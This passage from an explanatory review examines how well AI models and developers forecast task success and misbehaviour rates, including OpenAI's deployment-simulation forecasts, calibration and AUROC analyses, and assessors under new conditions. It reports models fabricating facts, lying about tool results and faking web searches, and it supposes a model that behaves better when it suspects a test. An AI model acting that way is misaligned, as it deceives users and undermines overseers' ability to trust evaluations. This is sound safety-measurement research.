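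Errors in a benchmark can have the same effect as a change in accuracy. For its preprint, the Princeton group also scored GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting on all 50 airline tasks and on the 26 without errors. Accuracy was 51.6% on the full set and 67.7% on the clean set, while the ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.19. When a faulty answer key marks confident, correct work as a failure, the model looks more overconfident than it is. This also adds high confidence ratings to the failures, which can lower the AUROC. The AUROC was 0.62 on the full set and 0.75 on the clean set. Some of the difference may be due to other ways in which the removed tasks differed.

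### Predictions made before the attempt

Rating finished work is easier in one respect than forecasting, because the agent can look back at what went wrong. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) studied forecasts in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* In their first experiment, they asked each model for the probability that it would solve each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, then separately had it try the tasks. They switched off hidden reasoning because a model that could reason first might solve the whole task before giving its prediction.

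Every model was overconfident, with an average prediction higher than its success rate. Most still had an AUROC above 0.5, so their predictions tended to be higher on tasks they could solve. Newer and larger models were not generally better on either measure. Among the Claude models, though, overconfidence fell steadily with general capability, and AUROC seemed to rise. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models, which showed no trend towards better calibration.

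In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested ten models on 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of longer tasks. A model could use up to 70 tool calls per problem, and after each call it estimated the probability that it would eventually succeed. For most models, the estimates didn't improve as the model became familiar with the problem, although the researchers had expected them to.

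Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning) were significantly better at separating successes from failures after submitting their answers than at the first step. GPT-4o was also the only model that became substantially less overconfident between those two points. The other three gained discrimination but stayed about as overconfident as before or became more so. The Princeton group found the reverse pattern on GAIA.

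The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, while their discrimination, measured by AUROC, first rose and then fell. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, which at first made these easier to distinguish from the problems they would fail. But their confidence on the problems they would fail also kept rising, more slowly, and by the later steps AUROC was below its starting value. A uniform rise in confidence would have worsened only calibration, but this rise also worsened discrimination because it came at different times for different problems. Several Sonnet models recovered when the researchers asked them to reflect on the answer they had submitted.

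Reasoning models did no better than the others in this experiment, and some did worse. The newest models in the study were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from late 2025, so the levels of overconfidence may be out of date. The finding that calibration and resolution changed separately is less likely to depend on which models the researchers chose.

### What the models did with their predictions

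Barkan and colleagues also tested whether better predictions led to better decisions. They offered each model a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task. The model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if it solved the task and losing $1 if it failed. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. As the series went on, the model could see earlier contracts and their results. They ran 512 such series.

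Since half of the contracts are within the model's ability, its average profit per contract is

profit = ½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

A model that accepts every task makes nothing, no matter how well its predictions rank them. The same is true on average if it can't tell which tasks it can solve, regardless of how many it accepts. A model that accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the others makes 20 cents per contract, while a perfect forecaster makes 50 cents.

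Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose even though its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 improved its AUROC slightly but hardly changed how many contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, again mostly because they accepted fewer.

These gains resemble what C's user could achieve by raising the threshold for supervision. The models could already tell the tasks apart to some extent, and they began to profit from this once they stopped accepting nearly every contract. This favours correcting overconfidence first, at least for a forecaster that already has some discrimination. But how well the forecaster ranks the tasks limits the profit from this correction. A model with perfect calibration and no resolution would have given every contract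 a 50% chance of success and earned nothing on average.

The models' stated probabilities improved less than their decisions did. Even after repeated failures, every model's average prediction stayed above 50%. Barkan and colleagues estimate that the models' choices were roughly rational given their own predictions and an aversion to risk. If so, the models lost money mainly because they acted on predictions that were too high.

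### Ratings other than confidence

If discrimination requires information about the individual task, there may be better ways to get it than asking for confidence. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested questions from cognitive appraisal theory, a psychological account of how people evaluate situations. Twelve models answered questions from 38 tasks in eight areas, including mathematics, coding and translation. After each answer, the model rated its confidence and six other things from 1 to 10. Three concerned competence (the effort the task took, the model's understanding of it and its ability to do it), and three were closer to feelings (pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to its goals). The researchers treated the ratings purely as signals and took no position on whether they reflect real introspection.

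For most models, another rating, usually effort or ability, separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. Low effort counted as a sign of success. On the standard tasks, each model's best rating beat confidence by an average of 10.1 points of AUROC (0.101) for commercial models and 8.4 for open-source ones. On harder tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points, respectively. Choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results inflates these figures a little, but effort and ability did best too consistently for that to explain the gains.

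Bhattacharyya and colleagues then applied Murphy's decomposition to the ratings. Averaged over the models, effort ratings had the lowest miscalibration and the highest resolution. Confidence ratings had reasonable resolution but much higher miscalibration, like C's forecasts.

The resolution result is more meaningful than the miscalibration result. To calculate either, the researchers had to convert the ratings into stand-ins for probabilities. An effort rating of 3 out of 10 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right, so a model's measured calibration depends partly on the conversion. The researchers discount the low miscalibration of the pleasantness ratings for a related reason: those ratings stayed close to the average. AUROC avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the ratings.

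The ratings also contained information that confidence lacked. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict failures from all seven ratings and compared it with one that used confidence alone. With their best method, using all seven raised the AUROC on the harder tasks by an average of 0.107 for commercial models and 0.169 for open-source ones. Averaging the seven ratings instead lowered the AUROC, because some of them are only weakly related to success. Recalibrating the confidence ratings could not have produced these gains, but a trained combination, like recalibration, needs a record of past answers.

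Which rating works best depends on the task. Effort ratings were usually the best guide on reasoning problems, while ability and confidence ratings did better on recall questions, where a model may produce a wrong fact as easily as a right one. Effort ratings remained informative after the researchers controlled for the length of the question and answer and for outside ratings of difficulty, so they seem to reflect something about how a particular model fares on a particular problem.

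Most of these results concern ratings given after an answer. In a final experiment with harder tasks, the models reflected before answering and could decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 28.2% of the time when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, it was right on 35.2% of the questions it answered after reflecting on its confidence, 39.4% after reflecting on effort, and 41.5% after reflecting on confidence, effort and ability together. Reflecting on effort and ability had made Gemini 3 Flash's ratings more informative, but it rarely declined questions it would get wrong, and its accuracy rose only from 52.4% to 53.2%.

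## What a developer's registered forecasts of misbehaviour rates show

AI developers also forecast how their models will behave, and they can check those forecasts against what a model does after release. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), Alan Chan proposed a test of this kind, called a "prediction evaluation". The developer sees the results of one set of tests and predicts the results of a second set before anyone runs it, and a judge then grades the predictions. Users put a model in far more situations than any set of safety tests can cover, so Chan wanted to measure how well a developer understands what its test results imply about other situations.

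In Chan's main example, a regulator writes the second set of tests, describes it to the developer and makes sure that the developer can't run it. The developer then predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each test. If the predictions are right only about half the time, the regulator might demand more testing or block the release. This standard is easy to meet, because a developer whose model succeeds at 80% of the tasks can be right 80% of the time by always saying yes. Chan also suggests a harder standard, in which the developer must predict better than a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size. Neither standard measures calibration unless the developer gives probabilities.

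Chan wasn't sure the exercise would be worthwhile. A developer that doubts its test results could run more tests instead. And perhaps nobody can predict such results well, in which case grading individual developers would reveal little.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has since forecast how a model would behave in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues applied a method they call deployment simulation to GPT-5.4 Thinking, which replaced GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, June 2026).

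The developer took a random sample of real conversations with GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were kinds of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. The developer used the share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour as its forecast for that kind. After GPT-5.4's release, it measured the actual rates by having the same grader check the model's replies to real users.

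The study used about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the team left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. Because the same grader produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, the comparison can't reveal misbehaviour that the grader always misses.

Chan wanted to keep developers from running the tests so that only insight into the model could make their predictions accurate. Deployment simulation, by contrast, estimates misbehaviour rates by running the model on a sample of conversations much like the ones it will face, so it can succeed even if nobody at OpenAI knows why the model misbehaves. The replayed conversations do need to resemble real use, and they seem to. When the team asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own behaviour came from real use or from an evaluation,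 it classed 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as evaluations. For conventional tests the figure was at least 98.9%.

### When the team registered its forecasts

The team registered its forecasts, hypotheses and statistical tests on the Open Science Framework, a public archive, on 6 March 2026. The paper says this was before the release, but two other dates suggest that the model was released on 5 March. The system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with each model, is dated 5 March, and the period for measuring real traffic, which was to start seven days after release, ran from 12 to 26 March.

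The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, keeping the same categories, hypotheses and tests. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The main forecasts therefore came more than six weeks after the model, and they count as forecasts only because the team had not yet seen the results. Outsiders can check when the team registered them but have to rely on the team's account of when it first looked at the outcomes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary, calls the predictions pre-registered and doesn't mention the April update.

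After looking at the outcomes, the team found two mistakes, both of which had made its baselines look worse than they were. It had miscalculated a baseline called Challenging Prompts, and it had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for "fabricated facts", meaning claims that the model presents as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. The registered rate was 74 per 100,000 replies, and the correct rate was 267.7.

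| Forecasts | Closer than the previous rate | p | Closer than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| 20 April, baselines corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The April update changed the direction of some forecasts as well as the p-values. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) contains simulated rates from before the update. Challenging Prompts covers nine categories of disallowed content. In four of them, the real rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the card's figures gave the correct direction only for extremism. They implied that hate would fall from 27 to 20 per 100,000, but it rose from 18 to 39. They were also wrong about sexual content involving minors, which rose, and violent wrongdoing, which fell. The April forecasts got all four directions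 right, but OpenAI had only the earlier figures when it released the model.

### How the forecasts compared with the baselines

Williams and colleagues also simulated the releases of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight, which gave them 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates. The correlation between the two was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

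The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

The main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a simple baseline, the previous model's actual rate in each category. The team scored each forecast with a version of the logarithmic score and averaged the differences between the two methods over the 20 categories. If each difference were equally likely to favour either method, the average would be at least as favourable to the simulation 66% of the time, so the data don't support the hypothesis. The simulation was closer in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than the baseline's because it scored much worse on fabricated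 facts and calculator hacking.

The second hypothesis concerned Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI uses the set in system cards and release decisions. Because these conversations are unusually difficult, models fail on them far more often than in normal use. The team converted these failure rates into forecasts by fitting a line, separately for each category, to the logarithms of three earlier models' test results and real rates. They could do this for nine categories of disallowed content.

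With nine categories, there are 512 ways to assign the differences to one method or the other. In the corrected analysis, 24 of them favour the simulation at least as much as the real data do, which gives the p-value of 0.047. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say the result should not be called confirmatory because the team had already seen the outcomes when it corrected the baseline. The registered analysis had given a p-value of 0.006, but a mistake had weakened the baseline it used.

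Three earlier models are also very few for fitting a line. For extremism, none of the three had failed any test, so there was no variation in the test results to fit, and the line predicted 0.1 per 100,000 when the actual rate was 4.6. This baseline is weak. Based on the published score differences, someone who repeated GPT-5.2's rates for the same nine categories would have gained about 95% of the simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts.

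The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. An automated audit of real conversations found none. This result is consistent with the hypothesis, but the calculation behind it assumes that the audit would detect any behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample.

### Why a correlation of 0.91 wasn't enough

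The forecasts correlated well with the outcomes but did not easily beat last year's numbers, and Murphy's decomposition explains why. It can be applied by treating every reply as one case in each category, so that a category's forecast rate is the probability given to all of its cases. The 20 categories are then the groups, and they have equal weight because each contains the same number of replies.

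The simulation and the previous-rate baseline both give each category its own forecast, so they group the outcomes in the same way and have the same resolution, which here is the variance in actual rates across categories. Their Brier scores can therefore differ only in the miscalibration term.

Williams and colleagues publish the three rates needed for this calculation in every category but don't do the calculation. The figures below are calculated from their rates for GPT-5.4. The first two rows are in squared units of incidents per 100,000 replies.

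| | Simulation | Previous rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution between categories | 9,635 | 9,635 |
| Miscalibration | 2,520 | 1,313 |
| Correlation with actual rates (log scale) | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Median error | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.5 |
| Within a factor of 2 | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The correlation is high for both methods because some categories of misbehaviour are so much more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies, and in about 2 it mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Anyone who knows roughly which kinds of misbehaviour are common will get a high correlation, and GPT-5.2's record was enough to learn which ones are.

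Forecasting the average rate of 72 per 100,000 for every category would give a mean squared error of 9,635, which equals the resolution. The simulation's error is 74% lower than that, and the error from using the previous rate is 86% lower.

The comparison of 2,520 with 1,313 is fragile, however, because the most common kinds of misbehaviour contribute most of the squared error. Fabricated facts account for 76% of the simulation's total, with a forecast of 127 per 100,000 replies and an actual rate of 322. Lying about the results of tools accounts for 77% of the baseline's total. GPT-5.2 did this in 65 of every 100,000 replies and GPT-5.4 in 207. The simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 was close, at 198.

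Leaving out fabricated facts would reverse the result, with 649 for the simulation and 1,225 for the previous rate. Leaving out lying about tools instead would give 2,649 for the simulation and 324 for the previous rate. Fabricated facts, the category with the most influence, may also be one of the hardest to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that removing personal details from conversations may cause false alarms in this category.

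All these differences are tiny on the scale of individual replies. The uncertainty term is about 7.2 million in the same units, roughly 750 times the resolution. Both methods can predict that fabricated facts are more common than extremism, but not which conversations will go wrong.

### Sorting the changes

A developer about to replace a model already knows the old model's rates and wants to know which will rise or fall. The previous-rate baseline can't help because it forecasts no change in any category, so its resolution for changes is zero.

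The simulation did better than Challenging Prompts at this kind of resolution. In the nine categories that Challenging Prompts covers, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across the three releases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). The simulation's only miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it forecast a fall but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000. Across all 20 categories, it got the direction of large changes right 84% of the time.

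The 12 out of 13 result warrants some caution. Only four of the cases come from GPT-5.4, and the team worked out the other nine after the models' release. Three of the six failures of Challenging Prompts were ties for extremism, where the models always passed. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9, so neither did much better than chance.

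A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot, so selecting cases by their outcomes doesn't show how far a developer can trust a forecast of a large change. Testing that requires selecting cases by the size of the forecast change. In the published rates, the simulation forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases, and the direction was right in 10.

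Murphy's resolution can also be calculated for the direction of each change. Counting changes of any size, the same nine categories give 27 cases over the three releases, and the rate rose in 14 of them. When the simulation forecast a rise, the rate rose in 9 of 11 cases, and when it forecast a fall, the rate rose in 5 of 16. Its resolution is 0.062, out of a possible 0.25. The simulation sorted rises from falls better than OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, which has a resolution of 0.028 when its ties are counted as a separate group. However, these cases aren't independent, since one change to a model can shift several rates together.

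### Biased levels and better comparisons

The simulation could get the directions right while getting the levels wrong because each direction forecast compares two simulated rates, one for each model. If the simulation makes a behaviour look rarer than it is, it should do so for both models, and much of the error cancels out. For harassment, for example, the simulated rates were 38 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 37 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56 and 63. The simulation missed the small rise but correctly showed little change. Comparing the simulated 37 with GPT-5.2's real rate of 56 would instead have suggested that harassment would fall by a third.

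Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rates with GPT-5.2's real ones gives a forecast change that reflects both the difference between the models and the simulation's bias. Across the 20 categories, these forecast changes have a correlation of only 0.39 with the actual changes on a logarithmic scale. Excluding calculator hacking raises the correlation to 0.73. For that category, the forecast implied that the rate would fall from 11 to 1.7, but it rose to 35.

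To find where such errors came from, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any gap between those results and the real rates had to come from the simulation, not from a change in what users asked. The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed.

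The simulation resembles forecaster C in the earlier example, who sorted the scenarios well but gave probabilities that were too high. Its forecasts can be corrected in a similar way. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of the two models' simulated rates removes any bias that affects both models equally. For harassment in GPT-5.4, this gives a forecast of 54 per 100,000 instead of 37. Over the nine categories with the necessary figures, the mean squared error is 112 for the corrected forecasts, 143 for the simulated rates and 122 for the previous rates. The gain is small and depends heavily on a few categories, but the correction needs no information from after the release.

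Forecasts based on older public conversations also ranked models with some success but estimated misbehaviour rates poorly. The team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, as an outside auditor could. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. They still identified the better of two models in a given category 63.9% of the time, well above chance.

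OpenAI's reports have moved towards forecasting changes in rates. In the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026, OpenAI reported "significant biases" in some of its estimated rates. By July, in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it was comparing one simulation with another and testing each difference for statistical significance. It forecast, for example, that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% of replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 40% increase. OpenAI used a significance threshold of 10% and didn't correct for the number of categories it tested, so some of the significant changes could be due to chance.

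OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a forecast of this type for coding agents inside the company. Coding agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems, so another AI model has to invent realistic tool responses. In 54,218 replayed tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The card presents this 53% reduction as evidence of how the two models compare within OpenAI, not as a direct measure of safety elsewhere.

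Registered forecasts of misbehaviour rates are useful evidence of skill only if the developer later scores them. The GPT-5.6 card reports that, for coding agents, monitoring of internal use showed increases in serious misbehaviour similar in size to those in simulation. But OpenAI couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts for ChatGPT, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. A developer can avoid this problem by running the old version of its method alongside the new one for one more release, which keeps the forecasts and outcomes comparable.

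### Forecasts without a stated margin of error

The team registered each of its 20 forecasts as a single rate and gave no range around it, so readers can't tell from its record whether it knew how uncertain its forecasts were. For example, its forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 for calculator hacking might have been a confident claim or a rough guess.

The scoring rule treated such forecasts as exact. If every reply had a 1.7 in 100,000 chance of calculator hacking, a sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 12 cases. The actual rate corresponds to nearly 250, which would be practically impossible if the forecast were exact. The team surely didn't think its forecasts were that precise, since it knew the simulation was imperfect.

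Ranges would have made this part of the team's judgment testable. Fifteen of the 20 actual rates were within a factor of 2 of the forecast, so the team would have been well calibrated if it had registered ranges of that width with 75% confidence in each, and overconfident if it had claimed 95%. Separate ranges for each category could also have shown whether the team knew which forecasts were least reliable, for example if it had given calculator hacking a much wider range than harassment.

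## Whether calibration or resolution carries over to untested conditions

OpenAI could score its forecasts because users had hundreds of thousands of conversations with GPT-5.4 within weeks, and a bad forecast did little damage. The forecasts that matter most concern conditions that have produced no outcomes yet, such as the first time a model manages a company's security or helps to train its own successor. The first serious failure under such conditions could be irreversible, so forecasters can't collect a record of failures and then recalibrate. People who rely on these forecasts have to judge them by the forecaster's record under other conditions. Whether the forecaster's calibration or resolution carries over depends on how the new conditions differ from the old ones.

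### Three changes to the same forecasts

Forecaster B flagged 25 of the 100 test scenarios. B gave each flagged scenario a 60% chance of misbehaviour and each of the other 75 a 6.7% chance. B flagged 15 of the 20 scenarios in which the model misbehaved (75%) and 10 of the 80 in which it didn't (12.5%). A flag was therefore six times as likely when the model misbehaved as when it didn't, so the flag's likelihood ratio is 6. The likelihood ratio for the absence of a flag is 25% divided by 87.5%, or 0.29.

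Suppose that under new conditions the model misbehaves in half of the scenarios, but the likelihood ratios stay the same. Out of 160 scenarios, B flags 60 of the 80 with misbehaviour and 10 of the 80 without. The true frequency behind the 60% forecasts is now 60/70, or 86%, and behind the 6.7% forecasts it is 20/90, or 22%. Both forecasts are far too low. The AUROC is still 0.81, because it compares scenarios that had misbehaviour with scenarios that didn't, and the number of each makes no difference. (Murphy's resolution actually rises, from 0.053 to 0.099, because a base rate of 50% leaves more variance to explain.)

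Correcting B's forecasts requires only the new base rate. The odds of misbehaviour were 1 to 4 and are now 1 to 1, so B should multiply the odds in each forecast by 4. Odds of 1.5 become 6, which is 86%, and odds of 1/14 become 4/14, which is 22%. But under untested conditions nobody knows the new base rate.

The base rate can also reach 50% because the new conditions contain more dangerous scenarios, even if the model behaves as it did before in each kind of scenario. If B flags 130 of the 160 scenarios, the model misbehaves in 78 of those and in 2 of the other 30. B is still perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC falls to 0.66 because the flagged group now includes 52 of the 80 scenarios in which the model behaves well.

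A third possibility is that the same signs predict different behavior in the new conditions. B might have flagged scenarios with an obvious temptation, and the model might now treat those as likely tests. If it misbehaves in 8 of the 40 flagged scenarios and in 72 of the other 120, the base rate is again 50%, but B's ranking is worse than chance.

| Conditions | Frequency behind 60% | Frequency behind 6.7% | Miscalibration | AUROC |
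|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 60% | 6.7% | 0 | 0.81 |
| More misbehaviour, same likelihood ratios | 86% | 22% | 0.043 | 0.81 |
| More dangerous scenarios, same behaviour in each kind | 60% | 6.7% | 0 | 0.66 |
| Model suspects that flagged scenarios are tests | 20% | 60% | 0.253 | 0.35 |

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves theorems for medical predictions that correspond to the first two changes. In diagnosis, a model predicts a disease from the symptoms it causes. If the disease becomes more common but causes the same symptoms, the AUROC stays the same and calibration fails. In prognosis, a model predicts a later event, such as a heart attack, from its causes, such as age and cholesterol. If the patients are older but the risk at each age is the same, a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated and its AUROC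 changes.

By the same reasoning, a forecaster who predicts misbehaviour from the situation a model will face is making a prognosis, so the forecaster's calibration is more likely to carry over to untested conditions than their ranking of cases. The reverse is true of a monitor that looks for traces of misbehaviour after the fact, because it is making a diagnosis.

Both theorems assume that the link from cause to effect stays the same. If the new conditions alter that link, as they do for a model that behaves better when its input looks like a test, van Amsterdam concludes that neither calibration nor resolution can be assumed to carry over. The calibration theorem has two further requirements that are hard to meet. The forecasts must be right for every combination of features, which is the strong calibration that Van Calster and colleagues consider utopian, and every kind of case in the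 new conditions must also have occurred in the old ones.

In 1,170 later tests of 342 models for cardiovascular disease, changes in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This is some evidence that the two kinds of model differ, but only 16 of the tests involved diagnostic models, and the data included no measure of calibration.

### Assessors on new tasks

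Researchers have directly tested how well forecasts of AI performance carry over to new conditions. Many of these tests use an assessor, a separate predictor trained to estimate whether an AI system will succeed at a task. An assessor's forecast usually depends only on the task, unlike a model's rating of its own finished work.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. A language model rated each question's demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs, from 0 for no demand to 5 and above. A further rating measured how hard the answer is to guess. For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict from these ratings which questions the model would get right.

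They compared this assessor with two that worked from the text of the question. One used word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and the other was a fine-tuned language model. To create unfamiliar conditions, they kept whole tasks or benchmarks out of the training data. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks: AUROC, ECE | New tasks: AUROC, ECE | New benchmarks: AUROC, ECE |
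|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84, 0.01 | 0.81, 0.02 | 0.75, 0.04 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84, 0.04 | 0.79, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.12 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81, 0.03 | 0.74, 0.05 | 0.48, 0.11 |

The usual alternative is to give every question the same forecast, the model's average accuracy, as forecaster A would. This method has an AUROC of 0.5 under all conditions, and Zhou and colleagues note that it is calibrated only on familiar data.

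On new benchmarks, the assessor based on demand ratings kept its calibration better than its ranking. For OpenAI's o1, the ECE rose only from 0.011 on familiar tasks to 0.015 on new benchmarks, while the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71. This resembles the case in which B faced more dangerous scenarios, and van Amsterdam's theorem would suggest it, since the assessor works forwards from a task's demands to whether the model can do it.

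Two assessors can do about equally well on familiar tasks and very differently on new ones. In forecasts for GPT-4o, the word-embedding assessor had an AUROC of 0.85 on familiar tasks, only 0.03 lower than the assessor based on demand ratings. On new benchmarks, its AUROC fell to 0.40, which means the assessor tended to give higher forecasts to questions GPT-4o got wrong than to those it got right. The demand-based assessor still had an AUROC of 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think demand ratings make an assessor less likely to learn accidental features of the training questions.

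They attribute most of the remaining losses to gaps in the data. The 20 benchmarks don't cover every combination of demands, and few questions were too hard for the strongest models. They expect that wider coverage could make forecasts for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar ones. That seems achievable for ordinary question-answering, but it requires collecting outcomes from more kinds of task.

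### How much a ranking can be used for

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by many of the same researchers, gives less favourable results for calibration. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained assessors on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, and tested them on BIG-Bench-Hard, a set of reasoning problems. They combined four ways of representing the text with three kinds of classifier, for 41 language models, 38 of which had results on BIG-Bench-Hard. The assessors' forecasts were worse on the new benchmark, "especially in calibration". An assessor trained on a single benchmark probably carries that benchmark's success rate over to the next, whereas Zhou and colleagues trained theirs on many benchmarks with different success rates.

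Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured how useful the forecasts are for deciding which questions to let the model answer. A user could reject every question whose forecast is below some cut-off and let the model answer the rest. An accuracy-rejection curve plots the model's accuracy on the remaining questions against the share rejected. The curve shows the largest share of questions the user could accept while keeping errors below a chosen tolerance. They call this the predictably valid region.

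If a developer tolerates misbehaviour in 10% of unsupervised scenarios, it can leave B's 75 unflagged scenarios unsupervised, because the model misbehaves in only 6.7% of them. The region is then 75%. At a tolerance of 5%, it is zero. If the base rate rises to 50% and the likelihood ratios stay the same, B's AUROC doesn't change, but the model misbehaves in 22% of the unflagged scenarios, so the region is zero even at a tolerance of 20%.

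In the experiments, most assessors did little better or worse than chance even on new questions from the familiar benchmark, and the best had AUROCs near 0.7. For tolerances stricter than 5%, the region was close to zero for every assessor. On BIG-Bench-Hard the regions were even smaller, and different combinations of model and assessor ranked highest.

These regions are also more favorable than a user could expect in practice, because the benchmark uses the test outcomes to find the best cut-off. A user who faces new conditions has to choose the cut-off beforehand, which requires either calibrated forecasts or some outcomes from those conditions. Without either, even a good ranking is hard to turn into an acceptable error rate.

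### New systems

Developers often have to forecast how a new system will behave, as well as how it will perform on new tasks. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on three benchmarks for coding agents and tested it on a fourth. The predictor adds a rating for the language model to a rating for the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools), subtracts the task's estimated difficulty, and converts the result into a probability of success. It ranked outcomes better than a baseline that uses only each model's success rate. They scored it only by AUROC, which does not measure calibration. They also left out language models that were not in the training data, because the predictor has no rating for them.

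Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested a predictor's calibration on models it wasn't trained on. The predictor uses the first steps of a coding agent's run to predict success or failure, and stops the run once its confidence in either outcome reaches 95%. Cao trained it on runs by some of ten models, then compared its confidence with the actual results for one of the others. The dataset had 4,989 runs on a shared set of 500 tasks.

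Cao then corrected the forecasts for each new model's actual success rate, the same correction that restored B's calibration, but two errors remained. Forecasts of success for GPT-5 mini were still about 14 percentage points too high, and forecasts of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 11 points too high. These errors persisted when Cao changed the training models, the selection of tasks and the stopping threshold. This suggests that for these two models, both the base rate and the meaning of the early signs of success or failure had changed.

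However, the typical difference between two models was only about 2 points for forecasts of success and 4 points for forecasts of failure, and Cao could not reproduce the two large errors on a second benchmark. Even this partly successful correction used the new model's outcomes, which a developer wouldn't have before the first run.

### Safety behaviour

Fewer studies test forecasts of safety under unfamiliar conditions. The closest to the experiments above is *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a Microsoft study of guardrails, which are classifiers that block attacks and harmful requests. A company that promises not to read its customers' messages can't check whether its guardrail decides correctly. The researchers therefore trained other models to predict whether each decision was correct. They trained on 12 safety datasets and tested on a thirteenth, repeating this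 until every dataset had been the one left out of training.

On unfamiliar datasets, ranking partly carried over but calibration did not. For five predictors and three guardrails, the AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.78 and the ECE from 0.21 to 0.35. The forecasts that ranked best had an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.31 for assuming that the guardrail is always right. Faulkner and colleagues calculated the ECE within each dataset before averaging, so forecasts that were too high on one dataset couldn't cancel out forecasts that were too low on another.

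The ranking was still useful. With the best predictor for each guardrail, a company could keep the top-ranked 24% to 36% of decisions with an error rate of no more than 10%, compared with 33% to 44% for all decisions. Faulkner and colleagues recommend using the forecasts to decide which decisions need another check, not to estimate the guardrail's accuracy. As in *PredictaBoard*, though, the cut-offs for the 10% error rate were chosen with the outcomes already known.

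Ranking held up better than calibration in this study, but Zhou and colleagues found the opposite, so neither property always holds up better.

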